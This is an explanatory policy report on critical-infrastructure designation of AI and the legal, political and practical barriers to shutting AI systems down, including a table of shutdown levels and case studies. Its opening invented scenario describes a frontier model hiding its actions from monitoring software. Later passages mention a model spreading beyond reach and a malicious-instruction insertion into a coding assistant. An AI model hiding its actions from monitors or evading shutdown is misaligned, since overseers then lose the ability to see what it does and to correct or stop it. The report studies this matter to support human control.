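# Critical infrastructure status and the shutdown of AI systems

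## What do "critical infrastructure" and "shutting down an AI system" mean?

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, public health or safety, typically power grids, payment networks and water supplies. Governments and advocacy groups now debate whether AI should count and, if so, whether the status should cover the models, the companies that make them or the data centres that run them. Supporters mostly want better protection against attack. But the status is meant to keep systems running, which could be a problem if an AI system ever needs to be shut down.

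In an invented case, a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, drafts notes in hospitals, screens payments for banks and helps military analysts sort intelligence. Engineers discover that it has been hiding some of its actions from the software that monitors it. They want it stopped, but officials reply that it cannot be turned off. The officials might mean that a law forbids it, that no minister is willing to oppose the banks and the generals, that hospital wards would be in trouble by morning, or that nobody in the room controls the copy on the military network.

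Parts of this case already exist. In February, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon and other security agencies use its Claude models extensively for "mission-critical applications" such as intelligence analysis (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure. But some of the evidence for dependence is weaker than it looks. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes fraud detection at banks, but also says banks have used AI for that for over a decade. Much of that software presumably predates today's frontier models and would keep running if one of them disappeared.

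### What the statute covers

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, and the definition is now in 42 U.S.C. 5195c. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on its security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

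The definition covers virtual systems, so a model can qualify even though it is software. Whether it qualifies depends only on the effects of losing it, and a cyberattack, a flood or a deliberate shutdown could incapacitate it equally. So the better a model fits the definition, the more harm shutting it down would cause, whether or not anyone has formally designated it as critical infrastructure.

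The same section states the aim, as national policy, that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and as harmless as possible. It does not require owners to keep a system running or penalise them for stopping one. It also establishes a centre for modelling infrastructure failures and authorises $20 million for it in 2002. Any stronger consequence of designation, the formal decision to class something as critical infrastructure, has to come from other laws and directives.

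It also matters what kind of thing the government designates. The Congressional Research Service report *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes federal programmes that use different units. There are 16 designated sectors. A 2024 presidential memorandum called for a list of "systemically important entities", which are organisations. Another list held 1,404 individual assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates these programmes, also has a catalogue of 55 national critical functions. Even within one list, the unit has varied. In an early round of nominations, San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations individually. By 2006 the resulting database had 77,069 entries, including some petting zoos.

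In AI, the sector would be the whole industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the president to designate the sector, defines it to include model development, computing facilities, chip design and manufacture, and the services that deliver models to customers. A developer such as Anthropic would be an entity, and a data centre would be an asset. A single model would presumably be a virtual system, and only at that level would the status apply directly to what someone might need to switch off. A government could designate the sector and still shut down one model, just as energy stays a designated sector when one power station closes.

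An essential function is a service society needs, such as payments or power, not the firm or system that supplies it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the goal of policy built around functions is to make any single component less critical. Protecting a particular AI model is close to the opposite of that goal.

### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Engineers call running a model "inference" and running it for users "serving". To serve a model, an operator loads copies of the weights onto specialised chips, often in several data centres at once. A customer's software sends a request through a programmatic interface and receives the answer the chips compute, without the customer ever holding the weights. Serving takes far less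 computing power than training, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it.

The operator is often a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing in its own data centres. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through two services, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, according to AI Radar, a digest of AWS announcements. A hospital may use a model less directly, by buying record-keeping software from a vendor whose software calls the model through the cloud. The hospital's managers may not know which model it is.

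A shutdown has to pass through the same chain. Later that month, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown, a site that tracks outages, preserves the AWS notice on its page *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

Some customers, however, run a model inside their own closed network. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court declaration by Ramasamy, a witness for Anthropic, who wrote that the company's staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable the models, and that even an update needs approval from the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic had an interest in stressing this because the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in how the military used its technology. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company took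 the same position before a federal appeals court in April. If this account is right, an order addressed only to the developer would leave the Pentagon's copy running, and someone on the government's side would have to stop it.

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download reduces control further. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that preventing use of the model then becomes very challenging.

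### The levels of shutdown

Shutdown can therefore mean anything from stopping one job to destroying the model. The actors below either have practical control or might compel those who do.

| Level | What stops | Who feels it | Who can act | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a running task | One job, or one user's access | That user | Customer, developer or cloud provider | Yes, though actions already taken stand |
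| Remove the model from one customer's systems | That customer's use of it | The customer and the people it serves | Customer; a regulator or court with power over it | Yes, but reinstalling may be slow |
| Withdraw the model from users | Access for every customer the operator serves | All of them, and users of products built on the model | Developer and cloud provider; a regulator or court by order | Yes, while someone keeps the weights |
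| Close a data centre | Everything running on the site | Unrelated customers too | Site operator; a court by order; the utility, by cutting power | Usually |
| Halt training | Work on a new or updated model | Mainly the developer | Developer or site operator; a regulator or court by order | Yes, from saved progress |
| Delete the weights | All future use of the deleted copies | Everyone who relied on them | Each holder of a copy; a court by order | No, unless another copy survives |

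The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, makes several of the same distinctions. Large AI companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Officials writing the rules would also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. They would have to weigh the risk of any such step disrupting critical infrastructure.

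Withdrawal means ending users' access to a model while keeping its weights, so that the developer can restore it. The German broadcaster DW reported that Fable 5 came back about three weeks after the government's order. Withdrawal can also be selective. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* told customers that its other models would stay available. Decommissioning is permanent and includes removing the model from systems that others have built on it. Even a reversible shutdown can do lasting damage, for example if it delays a patient's treatment until it is too late.

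Closing a data centre is an imprecise way to stop a model. It can also shut down the systems of other organisations hosted there, such as a payroll firm and a university, while the model keeps running at other sites. Colgan and colleagues place cutting the electricity last in their sequence of responses because it is "the least precise and costliest". It may also not work quickly. In two recent events they describe, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

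Halting training does not stop a model that is already in service. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat restricting training, inference and post-training (further adjustment of a trained model) as separate capacities that a government might need. Restricting inference is the relevant one when the dangerous model already exists.

Deletion is the only level of shutdown that cannot be undone, and it works only if every copy is deleted. The House bill would instead require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights. This keeps evidence for investigators and allows the system to be restored if the order was a mistake, but it also means that a dangerous model still exists and that someone could steal it or start it again.

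Developers, cloud providers and customers can often act on their own authority, within the limits of their contracts. A regulator needs legal authority to order a shutdown, and a court can order one only in a case brought before it. If private firms refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. Judges can also delay a shutdown by suspending or overturning an order that a company challenges.

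### Three kinds of barrier

Even if the officials in the invented case have found the right operator and the operator has a working off switch, three kinds of obstacle could still keep the model running.

A legal barrier is a rule that forbids or delays the shutdown. The clearest example is a continuity duty, a legal obligation to keep a service running or to get permission before ending it. A political barrier exists when the law allows the shutdown but the people who would lose by it can block it. For example, banks might lobby against it, generals might object, the developer might warn of ruin, and the minister with the power to order the shutdown might not use it. A practical barrier exists when an essential function would fail without the model because there is no fallback, meaning another model, older software or a manual procedure that can take over. For example, a hospital might have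 dropped its old software and no longer have enough staff to do the work by hand.

One way to tell legal, practical and political obstacles apart is to imagine removing them in turn. If officials would go ahead with the shutdown once a new law plainly permitted it, the obstacle is legal. If they would still hold back, but would act once every hospital and bank also had a working fallback, the obstacle is practical. Any resistance that remains after that is political. The remedies also differ. A legislature can repeal a continuity duty by a vote, but someone has to build a fallback, pay for it and practise using it. Political resistance may need another remedy, such as compensating those who would lose from the shutdown or giving the decision to someone they cannot easily pressure.

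None of the three covers a system that has spread to machines nobody can locate. That technical failure would remain even if the law allowed the shutdown, nobody lobbied against it, and hospitals were prepared for it.

In practice the barriers overlap, and official status can turn one into another. In March 2020 CISA issued guidelines on critical infrastructure workers to help states decide who should be exempt from pandemic closure orders. The agency called the guidelines advisory, but some business leaders cited them as authority for keeping their workplaces open, a claim that labour groups and local officials sometimes disputed. Some states then wrote the guidelines into their own exemption policies, which gave them legal force there.

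## Has AI been designated critical infrastructure, and what does designation require?

As of December 2026, the United States has not designated AI as one of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, water, communications and information technology. Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* on 20 November that industry groups had spent months pushing for the designation. Britain, the European Union and Australia have gone further than the United States with data centres and cloud services, but none of them has a category for AI models either.

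### How a sector gets onto the American list

The president decides which sectors count as critical infrastructure. The current list comes from National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024 to replace a 2013 directive. According to WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing threat information, the memorandum reaffirmed the 16 sectors and gave each one a federal department or agency to manage its risks. The Congressional Research Service says the whole federal effort rests on presidential directives of this kind. So a president could presumably add an AI sector by signing a new directive, and a successor could remove it the same way.

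NSM-22's future is a little uncertain. In March 2025 President Trump told officials to review all critical infrastructure policies, including NSM-22, and to revise them by 15 September 2025, according to *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley. The same order called for a national resilience strategy by June 2025, but the White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) a year late, so the policy review may have been delayed too. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting data centres, still treated NSM-22 as the governing framework in June 2026.

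There is also a test for new sectors. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to review the list in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and CISA, the department's infrastructure security agency, proposed four conditions. As Americans for Responsible Innovation set them out, they are roughly these:

1. The candidate is a collection of assets, systems or networks with a common function for the economy, government or society.
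2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would gain meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

Only the second condition resembles the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. The last two concern whether designation would be useful, so a vital industry can still fail the test. CISA describes the test as an aid to decisions, so the president does not have to follow it.

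CISA proposed evaluating space and the bioeconomy (industries built on biotechnology and biological materials) as new critical infrastructure sectors. In 2023, Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, also argued for adding space, because other sectors rely on satellites, which adversaries had already targeted. NSM-22 added neither sector. Senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate space sector made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

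Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks AI would qualify where these two failed. It argues that no existing regulator covers AI's risks at the necessary scale, and that threats such as stolen weights and poisoned training data have no parallel elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer to the objection to the bioeconomy, but it works less well against the objection to space. Officials rejected space because it was part of so many other sectors, and the group's main argument for AI is that it is part of nearly all of them.

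Everyone in government also has to agree on the lead agency, according to Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at Homeland Security. He said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that for space this was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". He expects agencies to fight over AI too, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy under Trump. He still thinks the government will eventually cover at least the frontier models, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology.

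### The two proposals of 2026

The American Security Project proposes the narrower change, asking the president to amend or replace NSM-22 so that AI data centres become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include only the largest sites, those with more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load, a threshold taken from a 2025 executive order on data centre permits. It would not include models or their developers.

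The think tank first points out that federal agencies have documented more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. Yet no federal agency is responsible for studying the risks to data centres or leading the response to attacks on them, and no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. The think tank calls for "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres should keep operating through attacks and accidents. It proposes doing this partly by duplicating equipment and spreading important workloads across distant sites.

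The August proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover the whole industry, including models, and the group wants CISA to lead. Its main worry is that a handful of companies build the foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath many other products, so one compromised model could cause problems in everything built on it. The group also describes a near miss from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

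That incident supports the case for better security, but the sensible first move in such a case is to pull the product quickly, which neither proposal covers in much detail. Both treat the loss of an AI service as the harm to prevent and don't address what should happen when the developer or the government is trying to stop the system.

Both reports rely on the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard hit three facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres, and reports that Iranian state media said the aim was to investigate whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes state media calling the targets "the enemy's technological infrastructure".

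The strikes are good evidence that a country at war will treat data centres as targets, but they are weaker evidence for designation because the buildings were abroad. The American Security Project itself notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI infrastructure in other countries. Making AI a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector probably would not have stopped a drone in Bahrain. A better argument for designation is that similar sites inside the United States could be attacked next, and nobody is responsible for preparing for that.

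### What the administration and the critics say

The Trump administration has been reluctant to treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector, but less reluctant to treat data centres as critical. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference in Maryland that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", naming communications infrastructure and data centres. He described AI itself as derived from what critical infrastructure provides. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* also reported that the agency was shifting its focus from broad sectors to the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm, which Andersen called the "crown jewels".

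On this view, the American Security Project's proposal has a better chance than the broader one. But the shift towards individual systems matters more for shutdown than the argument over a seventeenth sector. A list of crown jewels, unlike a sector, would name particular things that the government wants to keep running. Andersen's examples included grid connections and health care databases. If AI systems joined such a list, the designation would apply more directly to the systems someone might need to shut down.

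The administration has meanwhile worked on AI security in other ways. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies and officials would share information about AI threats. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first such centre built around a technology instead of a sector, because the government sees AI security as an issue for every sector. Similar reasoning kept space off the critical infrastructure list. The White House has also set up an AI task force but left CISA out of it. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts warned the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

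Critics object to designation for different reasons. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, considers critical infrastructure policy unfit for regulating AI. It calls the present policy "a rickety construction" with unclear boundaries, under which almost anything can qualify. The old federal database included petting zoos, which suggests that this complaint has some basis. A label that loose is unlikely to block a shutdown by itself, but it also gives officials little guidance on what deserves protection.

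Boguslaw objects to designation on grounds of surveillance and money. He reports, citing unnamed sources, that it would largely serve to increase monitoring of individual critics of AI, by making it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about citizens. The sourcing is thin for such a strong claim about purpose. The worry has some basis, though, because the American Security Project's own list of threats includes protesters and anti-AI groups who have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centres. Any system for sharing information about threats to data centres would probably include information about protesters, and whoever ran it would decide which groups were violent and which were merely angry.

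The money is easier to document because the proposals include explicit requests for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to coordinate financing and faster permits for new infrastructure, and Congress to fund security research. The American Security Project estimates that the extra investment needed by 2030 is $500 billion or more for computing capacity and $2 billion for physical and cyber defences. Much of this spending might be worthwhile. But an industry that receives public support as a national asset would also have more allies in government when someone proposed shutting part of it down, which would create a political barrier separate from any legal one.

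### ANCHOR-CI and the single company

An AI company might also get some official status even if no new sector is created. For nearly two decades, companies and agencies discussed threats in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, closed it in March 2025. On 1 July 2026 the department set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. FDD (2026), a national-security think tank, welcomed the return of a trusted forum at a time when Chinese hackers were seeking lasting access to American infrastructure.

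Hayden told CyberScoop that the programme gives CISA's director authority to add individual companies to existing sectors. If that is correct, the director could put OpenAI or Anthropic into the information technology sector without waiting for the president.

Other accounts describe a smaller power. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official writes that the director can now approve or remove any member of the sector councils, and suggests AI threats as a possible subject for one of the councils that address problems across sectors. Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), a summary of the federal notice, describes ANCHOR-CI as an advisory body. A seat on an advisory council lets a company take part in meetings, but it does not place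 the company's model in a protected legal category or prevent the company from withdrawing it.

The seat may also be less useful than it was. The old council gave participants liability protections, which reassured executives who wanted to discuss incidents in front of competitors and regulators. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reported that the new charter omits these protections.

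The programme's secrecy is more relevant to Boguslaw's complaint. The federal notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, puts law enforcement and intelligence officials in the same forums as company representatives. It also exempts the councils from the law that normally opens advisory committees to the public. The former CISA official says the councils' records remain subject to freedom-of-information requests. An AI company could take part with or without an AI sector, so designation would extend an existing arrangement.

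### What American status brings

Designation mostly brings help. Hayden describes a special category of organisations that the government identifies as part of a national critical function. Members can get threat intelligence, security software and help with handling incidents and keeping operations going, often free. The sector also gets a lead agency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes these agencies as non-regulatory bodies that mainly work with the industry.

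It is unclear how much help designated operators would get. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reported in November that CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff under Trump and had scaled back its assistance to operators. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote the Carnegie paper on AI dependence, said the existing 16 sectors were "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". He still expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and data centre operators, to receive critical infrastructure status eventually.

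Designation can also bring legal duties, most clearly incident reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 calls for covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. In June 2026, the American Security Project still described the detailed requirements as forthcoming. The law's underlying definition of an incident covers only events that occur "without lawful authority", so a developer that withdrew its own model would not have to report the withdrawal under this law, though the model's earlier actions might be reportable.

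Neither the statute nor any of these measures forbids an owner to close anything. The reporting law requires only information after something has gone wrong. If a power company cannot simply close a plant, that is because of utility law, which would exist without the designation.

Both proposals mention one stronger instrument, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to prioritise national-defence orders. The American Security Project supports a House bill, H.R. 5927, that would extend the Act's authority to designated AI infrastructure projects. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the lead agency coordinate the use of such powers to secure supply chains and speed up construction. Neither proposes using the Act to keep a dangerous model running, but other laws can attach powers to the designation.

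### Britain, the European Union and Australia

On 12 September 2024 the British government made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The government offered operators a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and better coordination with the emergency services. Like the American status, the designation imposed no legal duties on owners.

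In November 2025, after designating data centres as critical infrastructure, ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would regulate data centres with a capacity of one megawatt or more, or ten megawatts where a site serves only its owner. Operators would have to take proportionate security measures and send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Ministers had planned a cyber security bill before the designation, but decided to include data centres in it only afterwards.

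The European Union's approach is based mostly on legal duties. Its NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including providers of cloud computing and data centre services. It has no category for model developers, although one that also sells cloud services might be covered. Covered organisations must manage security risks, plan for backup and recovery, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Under detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in October 2024, a cloud service that is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes counts as a significant incident, but scheduled interruptions do not. An operator that shut down a model's entire service in an emergency might therefore have to file a report, but this requirement does not delay the shutdown.

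A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with hazards such as floods and sabotage. National governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify critical organisations in 11 sectors. Those organisations must generally assess their risks and prepare to resume essential services after a disruption. Digital infrastructure is one of the 11 sectors, but the directive exempts it from most of these duties because NIS2 already covers it.

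Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European supervisors also designate technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, taking into account how easily customers could replace them. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. A lead supervisor can inspect the listed suppliers and make recommendations to them, while DORA requires banks and other financial firms to plan how they would stop using a supplier.

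Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including data storage and processing. A data centre or cloud service can qualify if it mainly stores or processes data for government, or business-critical data for another critical operator. Its owner must then register the asset, run a risk management programme and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. The Act also gives ministers powers to direct operators, which are better classed as emergency law.

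| Regime | Who it covers | Ordinary duties | Continuity duty? | Bar on closure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sector designation | 16 sectors; AI has none of its own | Mostly voluntary cooperation; incident reporting for covered organisations | None from the label itself | No |
| UK critical national infrastructure | Data centres since 2024 | None from the label; the 2025 bill proposed security and reporting duties | No | No |
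| EU NIS2 | Larger cloud and data centre providers, among others | Risk management and incident reporting | Must plan for backup and recovery, but may end a service | No |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Organisations that national governments identify | Risk assessment and resilience measures; digital infrastructure mostly exempt | Must prepare to resume essential services after disruption | No |
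| EU DORA supplier list | 19 technology suppliers on the first list | Oversight by financial supervisors | None on the supplier from being listed | No |
| Australian Act | Some data centres and cloud services, among others | Registration, risk programme and incident reporting | Must manage risks to availability, but may end a service | Not among the ordinary duties |

Several of these laws require "business continuity" planning, which means being ready to recover from an interruption that the operator did not choose. This is much weaker than a duty to keep providing a service. A cloud provider can have an excellent recovery plan and still decide to stop offering a model.

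Two of the European laws give authorities ways to suspend a service or its use. Under NIS2, when milder enforcement against an essential organisation fails, authorities can seek a temporary suspension of a certification or authorisation for some or all of its services. This may not reach a service that needs no authorisation. DORA is more direct, because it lets national supervisors, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of a designated supplier's service until the supplier deals with the risks. EU legislators evidently thought that the use of a critical supplier's service might still need to be stopped.

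### Does designation make a shutdown easier or harder?

Supporters of designation can fairly argue that it would make an orderly shutdown easier. Before withdrawing a model, officials need to know which hospitals, banks and agencies rely on it for essential functions, and those users may not know themselves. A lead agency could collect that information in advance and make sure the most exposed users had a fallback. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the AI sector lacks asset mapping, and the American Security Project wants mandatory mapping of dependencies.

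The American Security Project's exercise would mostly map the links between water, electricity, communications and data centres, which show what a data centre needs to keep running. Much of the analysis from Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise concerns transformers and fibre-optic cables. For a shutdown, however, the important links are those from the model to the people who use it. Kolasky comes closer to this when he says that the task is to understand how each sector uses AI and what it depends on.

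DORA shows that a government can draw this second kind of map. European financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including which contracts support critical functions and how hard each supplier would be to replace. Supervisors then used these registers to choose the 19 companies on their list. A US agency could in principle demand a similar register for AI models without designating AI as critical infrastructure, though it would need the legal power to make companies provide the information.

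Opponents can reply that the label makes stronger duties more likely later, and there is decent evidence for this general pattern. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, NSM-22 acknowledged that voluntary measures had not done enough and that mandatory minimum requirements were necessary. Britain moved from a label to proposed duties in 14 months. American states turned CISA's advisory pandemic guidelines into legal exemptions much faster.

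But the duties in the British bill and the European and Australian laws mainly concern security, recovery and reporting. So far, the ordinary rules of these regimes do not require a data centre or cloud company to ask permission before ending a service. Critics who say that security standards will lead to a duty to keep services running are therefore making a forecast, and should present it as one.

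This forecast is more plausible for AI than for most industries because one of the two proposals already makes continuity the goal. If regulators made "continuity of compute" a minimum uptime standard, a deliberate shutdown could count as a breach. Duplicate data centres could also complicate a shutdown, because software that automatically moves work to a second site after a failure might restart a dangerous model there unless the shutdown covered the whole service. The spare capacity could instead run a safer model while engineers investigated the dangerous one.

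Drafters could avoid much of the legal problem by applying the standard to the essential function. A hospital, for instance, would have to keep its records available, but could use any working fallback to do so. The developer could still withdraw the original model, provided the hospital had practised using the fallback.

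## How does dependence make an AI system hard to switch off?

A hospital that has never practised working without an AI model cannot safely lose it, even if the law allows the model to be switched off. A hospital can become this dependent without anyone deciding that the model is indispensable. Staff start using it because it saves time. They gradually stop doing the work the old way, suppliers build other products on the same model, and eventually enough people would be worse off without it that some of them fight to keep it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

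### Work built around a model

Some dependence starts without management's approval. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators. Only one operator reported no unsanctioned use of public AI tools, and it had blocked them early. At the others, some interviewees thought 80 or 90% of people used these tools, and one admitted preparing a technical report with them.

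This use is widespread but shallow. The interviewees described people putting questions to chatbots, and none reported unsanctioned AI acting on its own or doing safety-critical work. If those chatbots disappeared, the water supply would presumably continue, though some reports would be late. The study left out hospitals and banks, and the senior managers interviewed may not know what their engineers do. Officially approved systems might also be more deeply embedded in operations, although the researchers describe formal adoption in these sectors as cautious and tightly controlled.

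When staff use AI tools secretly, the secrecy is a bigger problem for a shutdown than the amount of use. An operator cannot prepare a fallback for a tool it does not know its staff rely on. A register of supplier contracts, like the one European banks must keep, would not list an employee's personal account.

People rely more on a model as they adapt their work to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes ChatGPT users who had learned a model's quirks, written prompts to suit it and built processes around its outputs. Much of that effort is lost when the model is withdrawn, even if its replacement is better. One creative professional called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business".

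### Skills and staff

People may also get worse at a task once a machine helps them with it. In medicine, where experts have long worried about this, the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

Researchers studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs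 from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

That result is worrying, but the study's design is weak. Nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the season or the mix of patients might explain the difference. For example, doctors might have reserved the software for certain kinds of patient, which would have changed the mix in the unaided examinations.

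*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that looks more like a shutdown. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
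|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, because few doctors took part and some of the less experienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Still, the two studies together do not establish that doctors lose much skill within months, and even the Polish doctors could still do the job.

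Staffing is probably the more serious problem. A hospital can switch off its software if its specialists are a little out of practice, but it may be unable to if it has stopped hiring them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen, called "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect machines to take over a task, workers stop learning it and employers stop paying for the training, sometimes before the machines are good enough. The resulting shortage of trained people then makes automation more necessary. The paper gives no measurements for this argument, but it is plausible because a hospital can install software in weeks, while a specialist takes years to train.

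### Many services on one supplier

The third step is easiest to see in cloud computing. A fault in Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted services for about fourteen and a half hours, starting late on 19 October 2025. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Some customers who phoned call centres running on Amazon's software heard busy tones or silence.

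AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to a hidden flaw in the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at once. The slower copy overwrote the current list with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted that list because it was out of date. This left the database with no address. The automatic system could not repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

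Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but most of the outage came afterwards, from systems that had depended on the database. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it stalled when it tried to reconnect to them all. AWS had no established procedure for this. Some customers of a data-analysis service in every AWS region also could not run queries for over an hour, because the service relied on a login function in Virginia. Amazon's support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because another component was sending it bad data.

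None of this involved an AI model, so it is evidence only by analogy. It does suggest that a developer would struggle to list everything its model supports, since Amazon had not found all the dependencies inside its own systems. It also suggests that restoring a service after a withdrawal could take much longer than reversing the decision to withdraw it. But the outage was accidental and unannounced. A planned withdrawal could start with the customers who have working fallbacks and give the others more time, unless the danger was too urgent.

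In October, customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. But this fallback costs money, and firms may not pay for it even after a warning. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that an outage in the same region had taken many services offline four years earlier.

Shared reliance can also make the harm from a shutdown grow faster than the number of users. If one hospital loses its record-keeping assistant, a neighbouring hospital can take some of its patients, but if every hospital in the city uses software built on the same model, shutting that model down leaves none of them with much capacity to help the others.

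### Users and suppliers who want to keep it

Dependence also creates a political barrier, because people who rely on a model can campaign to keep it. This happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

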